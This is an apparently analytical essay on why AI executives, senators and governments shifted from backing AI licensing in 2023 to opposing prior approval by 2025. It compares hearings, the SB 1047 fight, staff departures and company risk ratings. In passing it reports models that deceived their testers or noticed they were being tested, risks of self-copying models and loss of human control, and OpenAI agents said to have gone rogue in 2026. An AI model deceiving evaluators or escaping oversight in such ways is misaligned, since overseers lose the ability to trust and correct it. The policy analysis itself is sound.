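Altman still believed in the danger. Earlier in the conversation he had listed bioterrorism, cyberattacks and the loss of control over self-improving models as big risks. He said his thinking about where the risks would appear had "evolved", but didn't say how. The summary published with Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview from that October, says accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. That may be a change in what he feared most, but it doesn't show whether he was less afraid overall.

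By his own account, Altman mainly changed his mind about the remedy. A chief executive could easily lose faith in the idea of a new federal agency after two years of dealing with Washington. But Altman didn't say what he had learned about government, and his remark to the Senate about learning "how the world works" was no more specific.

His most concrete evidence to the senators was about Europe. In Lima-Strong's transcript, he describes an in-joke at OpenAI about announcing a great new product that is "not available in the EU", because models go through a long process before they can be released there. He expected that OpenAI would be unable to offer some safe and useful models under such rules. This is a real drawback, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun to apply, so the delays he had seen probably came from other European rules. The delays show that regulation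 can slow a release, but not whether licensing the most dangerous models would be worth the wait.

In October Altman came closer to his 2023 position. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether it should be legal to release an AI agent that nobody owns or can trace. Altman called it "a question of thresholds". He thought most systems needed no oversight, but one with a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts might need some. In 2023 he had wanted systems tested for self-copying before release. He seems to have kept the idea of a threshold throughout but given up on the agency that was supposed to enforce it.

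Brad Smith of Microsoft gave less explanation for his position. He told the senators in May 2025 that pre-approval "would really slow innovation", but he could have foreseen that in 2023, when he proposed several checkpoints for highly capable models. No senator asked him what had changed. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about overriding state regulation at the end of the hearing, Smith supported letting the federal government lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He may still have favored some federal review of models before release, as long as the government could not block them.

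### Two years without a catastrophe

By the spring of 2025 about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and Altman urged Anderson to look at OpenAI's safety record. He told the senators that the company had worried that ChatGPT's factual errors would cause many problems, but that people had learned when to rely on it. So he did identify a fear that experience had reduced, but it was about wrong answers rather than catastrophe.

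OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use and misuse each one, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next, while the public gets used to the technology in small steps. Altman told Anderson that OpenAI learns to make systems safe by getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Even a person who is very afraid of AI can accept this as an argument against prior approval. If Altman is right, requiring approval could make AI more dangerous, because a regulator who held models back would also delay the lessons, and the public would face a bigger jump when a model finally came out.

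Anderson objected that the track record wasn't the issue, because people feared the sudden arrival of a system far more powerful than any before it. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise, and said a company had to care about safety at every stage as AI grew more capable.

I would expect anyone's confidence to grow after two uneventful years, but Anderson was right about how little the record proves.

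Even in 2023, Altman did not want licenses for existing models. People who shared his fear of future systems and people who thought it absurd would both have predicted that the models of 2023 and 2024 would cause no catastrophe, so the lack of one is not evidence for either view. It should mainly reassure people who had feared those models.

Gradual release works best for harms that a company can notice and repair. OpenAI can retrain a model that gives bad medical advice. It may learn much less from chatbots about agents that act on their own, which Altman called the most consequential safety challenge the company had yet faced. And no company can recall a model after publishing its weights. Yet Altman used OpenAI's experience to justify publishing weights. He told Anderson that the company had held back from open models as a precaution when it was unsure of their effects. He said the world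 now understood them well enough for OpenAI to release a very capable one, although he expected some people to misuse it.

Some observers treated the change at the Paris summit as a similar correction. An article on the trade and development website eTrade for all praised governments for turning from "speculative long-term risks" to immediate ones, such as risks to jobs. But it cited no finding since the Bletchley summit that the long-term risks were less likely.

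### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest argument that the 2023 warnings had framed the problem wrongly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were "normal" in their sense even though they transformed the economy. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Businesses first have to build products around a new capability, reorganize their work and deal with regulation.

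That argument is about jobs and growth. It doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a business to reorganize. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore address misuse separately in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and what society can do to help the defenders.

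Kapoor and Narayanan think that keeping dangerous AI scarce would be much harder than keeping nuclear weapons scarce. Inspectors can control enriched uranium, which is hard to make and essential to uranium bombs. AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. This objection applies to the central idea of the proposal OpenAI's founders made in 2023, which took the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to keep a capability scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make all these restrictions ineffective.

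Computing thresholds have the same weakness, as Smith warned in 2023, because a developer with a better algorithm could build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. Regulators could instead measure what a model can do, but only once the model exists. Doubts about computing thresholds are therefore a better argument against requiring a license to train a model than against requiring approval to release one.

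Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to licensing. They want governments to invest in the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means paying people who find and report security flaws, and using AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defenses work whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

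Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet was less secure in its early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that the US government has a poor record of funding resilience.

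That last admission is a serious problem for the proposal, because if governments neglect resilience, the practical alternative to licensing may be very little protection. A few months of scarcity could also help if defenders used them to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could provide that time. Their case against relying on licensing alone is strong, but it is weaker against a modest approval rule combined with the defenses they want.

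It also gives little support to companies seeking broad relief from state AI laws. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

This argument seems unlikely to have changed the executives' minds. They can't have accepted the claim that progress will take decades. Altman forecast AGI before 2029, and when Cowen asked how long it would be until AI ran 85 percent of a significant division of OpenAI, he answered, "Some small single-digit number of years." Executives could still have accepted the part about misuse, which doesn't depend on slow progress, but then one would expect them to campaign for resilience with some of the energy that went into campaigning for licensing in 2023.

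### DeepSeek and the cost of waiting

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed close to the best American ones and reportedly cost far less to train. Its app briefly overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded AI tool. The R Street Institute called this a "wake-up call" for American innovation policy. At the Senate hearing in May, Senator Cynthia Lummis estimated that the United States led China by only about six months.

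Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked for relief from both copyright rules and state AI bills. Altman told Anderson that people should approach AI with caution but not fear, or others who used it would overtake them.

DeepSeek's example supports two arguments against licensing. The first is that American rules can't keep a capability scarce if a Chinese company can publish something similar a few months later. The second is that the American lead is too short to allow for regulatory delay. How much a license would shorten that lead depends on its design. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a review delays each release by three months while the developer keeps training the next model. The lead in released products shrinks to three months and stays there. If the developer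 also has to stop training during each review, it loses more time with every model, and the lead soon disappears.

Yet when Cruz asked all four witnesses how important DeepSeek was, Altman answered, "Not a huge deal," and Smith said that Microsoft had already been following the company as one of several promising Chinese startups. If they meant this, DeepSeek can't have changed their minds much. It may have mattered more to their audience. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, a data center company, told Cruz that it had made a much broader public aware that China was a formidable competitor.

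The argument also predates DeepSeek. In September 2023, Fortune reported, Cruz warned that stifling innovation might let China "out-innovate us". In 2025 he added a comparison with Europe, whose economy he said had been about the same size as America's in 1993 and was now far smaller. He blamed European regulation, but he attributed the American lead to shale oil and gas as well as technology, so even on his account regulation explains only part of the gap. Vance gave a similar reason in Paris, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". These are reasons for a policy, but they don't explain a change of mind in Cruz's case, because he already held the same view in 2023.

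### Why a nearer AGI might favor speed

Executives who expected AGI within a few years wanted fewer restrictions on it, perhaps because they feared a rival more than the technology. Someone with that fear can reasonably want to move faster as AGI approaches.

Suppose that an AI accident would do 100 units of harm, and that a few months' delay would lower its probability from 10 percent to 8 percent. The delay is then worth 2 units. Suppose also that China reaching AGI first would do 20 units of harm. If AGI is far away, the United States has time to catch up after a delay, which might raise China's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points. That costs 0.4 units, so the delay is worthwhile. If AGI is close, the same delay might raise China's chance by 20 points, at a cost of 4 units, and speed becomes the better choice. The danger of an accident is the same in both cases. (All of these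 numbers are invented.)

The argument for racing China depends heavily on what the speaker fears. If the main danger is that humans lose control of AI, an uncontrolled American system could be as bad as an uncontrolled Chinese one, and winning the race would protect nobody. The argument works better if the main danger is a hostile government using AI it controls. It also assumes that China would not slow down if the United States did, whereas OpenAI's founders had proposed in 2023 that the leading developers coordinate.

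Smith also defined the race mostly in commercial terms at the hearing, saying that the most important factor was whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Losing customers in Africa to a Chinese company would hurt Microsoft and reduce American influence, but it is a much weaker reason to accept a higher risk of catastrophe than losing a military contest.

### Signs of a sincere revision

People who sincerely change their minds can usually say why and roughly when. They also tend to act differently, sometimes against their own interests. A sacrifice that someone would be unwilling to make without holding the belief it expresses is called a costly signal. An executive who had lost faith in licensing but still feared catastrophe might support another binding rule that would cost the company money. One who mainly feared China might give up profitable sales to keep technology from China.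 It is harder for executives to show this way that they have become less afraid of AI, because relaxing precautions usually saves a company money.

Altman gave a vague reason for the change and didn't date it or connect it to an event. He also didn't offer Anderson or the senators a binding replacement for the licensing agency. OpenAI did change its conduct in 2025. It planned an open model, and it loosened the limits on offensive pictures in its image generator because, Altman told Anderson, "we couldn't point to real world harm". Both decisions could mean that OpenAI had become less worried about its current models, but they could also mean that it wanted to please its users and compete with DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence of what Altman believed.

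Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who compared Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimony and asked what had changed. The main guess there is that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood. His TED interview is some evidence against that, because in it he admitted dropping the licensing proposal and still described the risk of losing control of AI. His next change of position, in July 2026, at least followed an identifiable event. He backed legislation to slow AI development after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

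## The case that speakers and settings changed more than minds

By 2025, different people were speaking about AI risk for many governments and some companies. Altman and Brad Smith held the same jobs as in 2023, so it makes sense to ask what changed their minds, but even the same speaker may sound different when a new audience asks new questions. Some reversals may also be smaller than they look, if people remember the 2023 proposals as broader than they were.

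### An example with ten officials

Suppose ten officials choose the theme of a government's statement on AI by majority vote. Six want to lead with danger and four with opportunity, so the statement leads with danger. An election then removes three of the six, and their successors all prefer opportunity. The next statement leads with opportunity, by seven votes to three, although nobody has changed their mind.

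If officials who prefer danger as the theme score 8 out of 10 for worry and everyone else scores 3, the average score falls from 6 to 4.5. That drop is moderate, but the published theme reverses completely, so anyone comparing the two statements would overestimate how far opinion had moved.

The statements would look the same if there had been no election and three of the six had read new research and become less worried. Telling these cases apart requires following individuals. The seven officials who stayed had the same scores after the election as before.

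Replacing one person can be enough to reverse a group's statement if power in the group is unequal. If the chair of a ten-member group writes the statement alone, a new chair can reverse it even if the other nine members stay and disagree with the change.

### New governments and a new host

The United States is the best example of this. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the country at Bletchley. Trump defeated her in November 2024, and JD Vance spoke in Paris three months later. The American message could therefore change without anyone in the old administration changing their mind.

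The same election gave Republicans the Senate, and Ted Cruz became chair of its Commerce Committee. Cruz had already warned in 2023 that regulation would help China, but in 2025 he could choose the subject of a hearing and open it himself. In the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he called AI "a sleeper issue in this last election" and said that Americans wanted policies focused on innovation. He offered no evidence for this. If people voted for Trump mainly for other reasons, the change in AI policy was largely a side effect and is poor evidence that anyone had learned something about AI.

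Britain fits this explanation less well. Labour won the July 2024 election, and Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit. But Sunak had said just before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, while Labour had promised binding rules for frontier developers, so the change of party should have made the government more willing to regulate. Labour had also promised economic growth, which probably explains its enthusiasm for data centers better than any view about AI risk does.

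France had chosen the Paris summit's themes, so neither election explains the Paris statement. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from 30 countries, whereas more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to CSIS. The larger crowd made agreement harder but helped France attract investment in its AI companies, including Mistral, a Paris developer founded in 2023. A month after Bletchley, Macron had complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. He already held this view, so a change of host was enough to change the summit's subject.

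Some of the roughly 100 side events in Paris continued the earlier discussion of new risks from frontier AI, particularly loss of human control, and CSIS describes Yoshua Bengio as "omnipresent" at them. Many companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul, but none presented its safety framework at the summit, where they showed new products instead.

Few officials spoke for the same institution throughout the period. The most useful comparison is Ursula von der Leyen, who led the European Commission in both 2023 and 2025. In September 2023 she quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. At the Paris summit in February 2025 she said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and promised money to compete for it. A change of speaker can't explain the difference, so either her views or her sense of the occasion had changed. Matt Clifford, who helped to organize the Bletchley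 summit and then wrote Britain's AI opportunities plan, is a weaker case because he did different jobs for different governments.

### Who left OpenAI, and who arrived

OpenAI's 2023 proposal for governing superintelligence names nine people: the three founders who wrote it and six others whom OpenAI thanked. At least five of the nine had left OpenAI by the end of 2024: Sutskever, John Schulman, Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Helen Toner, a former board member. Mira Murati, who signed the extinction statement as chief technology officer, had also left.

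Jan Leike gave the most critical reasons for leaving. He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than humans. When he resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). The company had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough for its research. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders left. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously.

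Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives on their readiness for AGI, left that October on better terms. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about them, they still recognized the problem, and Lawfare's conclusion goes too far. Leike's complaint was about priorities, and people can take a danger seriously while giving the work on it less computing power than they promised.

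Brundage thought that proposals to race a competing country as fast as possible were especially bad, because a race would encourage companies to cut corners on safety. Five months after he left OpenAI, the company asked the White House for policies to help America stay ahead of China. He might not have stopped that if he had stayed, but his departure left OpenAI with one fewer senior person likely to object.

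In the example of the ten officials, an election removes three people for outside reasons. But Leike left because he already disagreed with the leadership, so his departure was partly a result of the company's change of direction. His leaving may also have pushed that change further, since the people most likely to resist it were no longer there.

The company's political staff changed as well. In August 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI's new vice president of global policy was Chris Lehane, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and run policy at Airbnb (*OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*, 2024). A former employee described OpenAI's staff before he arrived as "high-minded", according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Lehane told Axios (March 2025) that it was time to accelerate AI policy for the Trump era.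 Axios wrote that the top companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to projecting confidence about beating China.

Lehane's arrival fits the change in tone better than the change in policy. News of his appointment came nine days after Jason Kwon sent OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047, although Lehane may have been advising the company before then. He also did not replace Altman, who gave the 2023 and 2025 testimony himself. New staff don't easily explain the next change either. In July 2026, the same chief executive and the same administration held talks before the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and the company made "many changes" during those talks, Fortune (2026) reported.

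### Two hearings with different questions

The Senate called Altman's first hearing "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" and his second "Winning the AI Race". Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the first, in 2023, by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, he said that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and must not repeat the mistake. Cruz, by contrast, credited light regulation for the internet's growth in the 1990s and wanted Congress to do the same for AI.

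Cruz also mocked proposals for testing regimes and official guidance, and criticized companies that had asked for rules, saying that "many in the industry foolishly have supported such paternalism". Any witness planning to repeat the 2023 licensing proposal would have known that the chair opposed such rules. Altman, speaking soon afterward, told the committee that Cruz's remarks had inspired him and that what happened with the internet needed to happen again.

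The senators had changed almost completely too. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported a federal AI agency at the 2023 hearing. None of them sat on the Commerce Committee in 2025. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the committee, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side, was proposing European-style preapproval. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential", and PBS said they all wanted the United States to stay dominant in AI.

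Witnesses gave different kinds of answers because senators asked them different questions. In 2023 John Kennedy asked the witnesses for rules. In 2025 Tim Sheehy asked witnesses to say in five words or fewer what they needed from the government to win the race. Smith began with "more electricians". A proposal for safety audits would have been an odd answer to that question.

Amy Klobuchar appears to have been the only senator who questioned Altman in person at both hearings. She raised payment for news organizations each time, so her concerns, at least, were fairly steady. In 2025 Altman told her he supported a risk-based approach, then within minutes told Cruz he opposed prior approval and told Schatz he opposed pure self-regulation. He may have meant all three answers, but people who each heard only one would have come away with quite different ideas of his position.

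Someone replying to Peter Wildeford's comparison of the two appearances guessed that Altman was fitting in with the mood. That explains well why he talked about chips and electricity. It is less convincing about licensing, because Schatz gave him an opening to name a rule he would support, and Altman said only that "some policy is good".

Altman's written answers after the hearing were also cautious. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the commitments it had made to the Biden White House. Altman replied that the company "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI, without saying whether it still maintained them. Asked about the Seoul commitments, he wrote that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" them. The answers may have differed mainly because the first question was about commitments associated with Biden. Schatz would presumably have welcomed a yes to both questions,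 but the Trump administration could also read the answers.

### How much of the 2023 position survived

OpenAI had only ever wanted strict rules for AI above a high capability threshold, where it proposed licenses. It preferred national or international regulators and warned against burdening smaller developers. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff in 2023 that a law shouldn't stop innovation by small companies, open-source projects or researchers. Some critics noticed these limits immediately. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023) quoted the sentence that exempted less capable models from "burdensome" licenses and audits, and took it as proof that Altman opposed regulation.

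Some of the ideas that sounded new in 2025 were also old. In 2023, Altman defended iterative deployment to Senator Chris Coons and told Blumenthal that users were "pretty sophisticated" about the models' mistakes. He held both views while asking for government licensing, so neither can explain by itself why he stopped asking for it.

Setting out OpenAI's position part by part shows where it held steady:

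| Part of the position | 2023 | 2025 | Did it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Licenses for models well beyond those on sale | A risk-based approach, with no threshold for licenses | Partly |
| Level of government | A national agency, later an international one | Federal policy in place of state laws | Mostly |
| Small developers and open source | Free of licensing | No new burdens proposed | Yes |
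| Outside testing | Audits required by law | External testing, perhaps under a framework the companies write | Weakened |
| Safety standards | Set by government, with outside experts | Worked out by industry, then adopted by government | Weakened |
| Approval before release | Specific tests a model must pass; an agency that grants and withdraws licenses | "Disastrous" | No |

When he answered Mazie Hirono in 2023, Altman distinguished current AI products from the future systems his proposal covered. He didn't repeat that distinction to Cruz in 2025. His defenders can say that Cruz asked about AI in general, but Altman could still have kept his old position by saying that prior approval would be disastrous for current products and necessary for AGI.

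Models were also closer to the threshold than this defense implies. When Ossoff pressed him for examples in 2023, Altman suggested requiring licenses for models that could help create novel biological agents or influence a person's behavior or beliefs. He was speaking off the cuff, and the second example, taken literally, would have covered some models already on sale. Still, someone with those capabilities in mind in 2023 should have found licensing more relevant two years later, when models were considerably better.

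In his TED interview, Altman disowned the licensing agency he had earlier supported, which shows that OpenAI's position did change. The argument that positions stayed the same is stronger for Google and Meta, neither of which had campaigned for licensing.

### When a new speaker is a strategy

A change of government can explain a new official message without any strategy by the companies, since OpenAI did not decide the American or British elections. But OpenAI did choose to hire Lehane, who by then had spent years helping Airbnb and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase through regulatory backlash, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* (2024). It may have hired him simply because it had become famous and needed someone who understood politics. If its leaders hired him to make regulation less likely, however, his appointment was part of strategic repositioning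 and not an alternative explanation.

Fitting an audience can also be hard to distinguish from strategy. A witness who talks about electricity at a hearing on data centers is just answering the question. Altman went further when he put a licensing agency first on his list for one committee and called prior approval disastrous in front of another. In the model of when a company endorses a rule, a hostile chair lowers R, the reputation a company gains by endorsing it, and may make R negative. If that was why Altman changed his answer, the audience and strategic explanations are the same. He had already given up the licensing proposal at TED four weeks before the second hearing, where no senator was asking the questions, so he was doing more than pleasing Cruz. But if he expected to testify soon, he might have wanted his answers to match.

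## Whether the timing follows evidence about AI or the approach of binding rules

The timing of these changes can help test the three explanations. If people changed their beliefs, their statements should change after new evidence about AI, in the direction the evidence supports. If companies repositioned themselves, they should praise rules while no bill is close to passing and turn against them as one gets closer. If new speakers account for the shift, the message should change after an election or an appointment, while people who stayed in their jobs keep saying much the same as before.

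The dates are hard to interpret because a company sees its own test results before the public does, and an executive can prepare for an election result months ahead. Anyone who opposes a bill, sincerely or not, will write to lawmakers shortly before they vote, so the timing of a letter alone reveals very little about whether the opposition is sincere. It is more useful to check whether the company was saying something different a year earlier, when no vote was near.

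### The dates side by side

The middle column of the table below includes elections among the events because they changed the prospects for binding rules. A dagger marks a statement that stressed opportunity, competition or the cost of regulation before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. All the marked statements except Britain's also came before Trump's election.

| Date | Evidence about AI | Steps toward or away from binding rules | Statements |
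| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March–May 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | EU works on its AI Act; Congress has no AI bill close to passing | Altman and Smith propose licensing; executives sign the extinction statement |
| June–December 2023 | No frontier model causes a catastrophe | European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act (June); Biden signs his executive order (October) | Microsoft endorses the Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September); † Cruz warns that regulation could help China (September); governments endorse the Bletchley Declaration (November); † Google's Walker asks for an opportunity agenda (November); † Macron complains about regulation (December) |
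| February–May 2024 | Experts release a draft international report on AI safety (May) | Wiener introduces SB 1047 (February 7); California Senate passes it (May 21) | Sixteen companies make voluntary commitments in Seoul (May 21) |
| June–August 2024 | OpenAI rates GPT-4o a low risk for helping with weapons | Wiener amends SB 1047 (August 15); Legislature passes it (August 28–29) | † Meta objects to the bill (June); † Altman publishes an op-ed on authoritarian rivals (July 25); † OpenAI opposes the bill, and Anthropic finds it probably worthwhile (both August 21) |
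| September 2024 | OpenAI rates o1-preview a medium risk | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (September 29) | † Altman publishes "The Intelligence Age", an essay on AI and prosperity |
| November 2024–February 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 (January 20); experts publish the full international report (January 29) | Trump wins the election (November 5) and revokes Biden's order (January 20); EU lists its liability proposal for withdrawal (February 11) | † Britain publishes its opportunities plan (January 13); Vance speaks in Paris (February 11) |
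| March–May 2025 | OpenAI warns that its models may soon help novices make biological weapons (April); Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (May) | House passes a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws (May) | OpenAI and Google ask for preemption (March); Altman drops the licensing agency (April 11) and calls prior approval "disastrous" (May 8) |
| June–December 2025 | OpenAI expects its next models to reach its "high" level of biological risk (June) | Senate removes the moratorium (July 1); EU duties for general-purpose models begin (August 2); Newsom signs SB 53 (September 29); Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws, and New York adopts its own frontier AI law (December) | Most frontier firms sign the EU code; Anthropic endorses SB 53; Meta praises it once it is law |

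Walker wanted to widen the discussion beyond governance fifteen months before Vance told delegates in Paris, in February 2025, that his subject was opportunity. Cruz and Macron complained about regulation in the same few months of 2023 as Walker. All three spoke before Trump's victory in November 2024 and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, so neither event can have prompted them.

In the spring of 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency while OpenAI was lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act. The company had the same leaders, staff and evidence in both places, but there was nothing to vote on in Washington, while the European Parliament was a few weeks from adopting its text. The strategic explanation predicts this pattern. But Altman could have held one consistent view, because the European draft covered products already on sale, and he told the senators he didn't want to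 license those.

Microsoft is a mild counterexample. In September 2023 it endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would have made a license conditional on pre-release testing and incident reporting, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI. Microsoft's support had held since May, while licensing had moved slightly closer to becoming law but was still not very close.

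Some company commitments coincided with progress on binding rules only by chance. Sixteen companies made their Seoul commitments on the day the California Senate passed SB 1047, but the summit's hosts had chosen the date of the summit. Apple joined the White House commitments in July 2024, as the bill was advancing through the Assembly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that Apple had just launched Apple Intelligence, which is enough to explain the timing.

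### Evidence of danger grew as support for rules fell

After his veto, Newsom asked outside experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), they concluded that evidence had grown for two of the main catastrophic risks: that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that people might lose control of the models.

Much of this evidence came from the companies. In late February 2025 OpenAI rated its technology a medium risk for such weapons, for cyberattacks and for acting without human oversight. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", repeating a warning from an earlier document. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early warning threshold for serious cyberattacks. Anthropic added stronger safeguards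 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also describes models that deceived their testers or noticed they were being tested, but calls these effects benign for now.

About three weeks after OpenAI's April warning, Altman told the Senate that requiring prior approval would be disastrous. In June, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the "high" level on its risk scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI's own evidence therefore gave Altman no reason to stop supporting licensing on the grounds that AI was less dangerous than he had feared.

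He could still have changed his mind about the remedy, for example because DeepSeek's R1 weakened the case for a licensing threshold based on computing power. Growing evidence of danger also doesn't settle what a government should do. The California experts quoted the international safety report's "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts on thin evidence may write useless rules, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late.

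Newsom's record fits a change in beliefs better than Altman's does. He vetoed one bill, asked for advice, received a report that said the evidence of danger was growing, and signed another bill three months later. But the second bill was much less demanding, and he might have signed a similar one in 2024.

### The summer of 2024

August 2024 offers the best chance to tell the explanations apart, because SB 1047 was close to passing and neither the election nor the release of DeepSeek's model had happened yet. Jason Kwon sent OpenAI's letter opposing the bill six days after Wiener amended it and a week before the Assembly voted.

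Kwon made most of the arguments that people later associated with 2025. OpenAI warned that California's bill would threaten the American lead in AI and said a federal framework would help the country keep its advantage "against countries like China". In the letter, Kwon also cited Altman's July op-ed in The Washington Post, which proposed sharing American AI with allies. Biden was president then, and Kwon praised his executive order. OpenAI was therefore not repeating a Republican administration's message, and its concern about China did not start with DeepSeek.

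Kwon also thanked Wiener's staff for "engagement with us over the last several months", so OpenAI had evidently been discussing the bill in private before opposing it in public. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was exaggerating only slightly, since Kwon had objected to who would enforce the bill's safety duties but not to the duties themselves.

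OpenAI's risk ratings at the time give little support to the idea that the company had become less afraid. It had rated GPT-4o a low risk for helping with weapons. In mid-September it rated o1-preview a medium risk, the highest level it had ever given a model, according to Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024). OpenAI had probably seen some of these results by the time Kwon wrote, or soon afterward. There is no sign that it withdrew its opposition in the two weeks before Newsom's veto.

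That rating was not especially alarming. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that o1-preview helped trained experts plan an attack significantly better than Google's search engine did, but that this result doesn't show whether the model could help a novice. Someone at OpenAI could have read the results and sincerely thought the bill was premature.

Changes in who spoke for the company explain only part of the shift in what it said. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI three months before its letter, so the timing fits that explanation, but Altman was still in charge.

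OpenAI first publicly opposed a binding American safety rule in the summer of 2024, when one was about to pass. That timing fits the strategic explanation well, but it also fits a consistent preference for national rules. Kwon's reasoning offers a way to distinguish the two. He argued that California's law was unnecessary partly because Washington was already acting, and his main example was Biden's executive order. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a company that sincerely wanted federal rules should have asked for a replacement or become more tolerant of state ones. OpenAI instead asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. It might also have lost faith in federal regulation by then, but that would be a second change of belief that also suited the company.

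### The winter of 2024–25

No such comparison is possible for the following winter. Trump won the election on November 5, and the Paris summit opened 97 days later. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. A company that softened its message in February could have been responding to a hostile new administration or to a stronger Chinese rival, and the timing fits both explanations.

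The technical evidence from January 2025 could also have made someone more worried about AI, more worried about China, or both. R1 made it look harder to keep powerful AI scarce. Days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, its first model rated medium risk for autonomy. The *o3-mini System Card* attributes the rating to better coding and research engineering, but adds that the model still did poorly on tests of real machine learning research.

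Britain is a partial exception, because it published its opportunities plan a week before DeepSeek released R1. France had also chosen its themes for the summit well in advance. The release may have made both governments more eager to attract investment, but it didn't start either policy.

Some of the change came before the winter, even though so much happened during it. OpenAI's turn against a binding safety rule and Google's interest in opportunity were already public.

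### Companies that saw the same evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about SB 1047 on the same day and reached different conclusions. Both companies were based in San Francisco, under the same governor and president, and had read the same public research. If either evidence or politics alone determined a company's position, they should have agreed.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business models don't obviously explain the difference. Both companies sell access to models whose weights they keep private, so openness of weights can't explain it either. Both also rely on investment from large cloud companies, Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Differing beliefs are a plausible explanation. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and a company that attracts people who are worried about AI will probably be more favorable to a safety bill.

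But Anthropic also had different incentives. It markets itself as the careful company, so favoring a safety bill would help its reputation more than it would help OpenAI's. Legislators had also just rewritten SB 1047 along lines that Anthropic suggested, which presumably made the bill less burdensome for it. In the endorsement model, Anthropic may have had a higher R, a lower C and a higher B than OpenAI, and we can't tell from its letter which mattered most.

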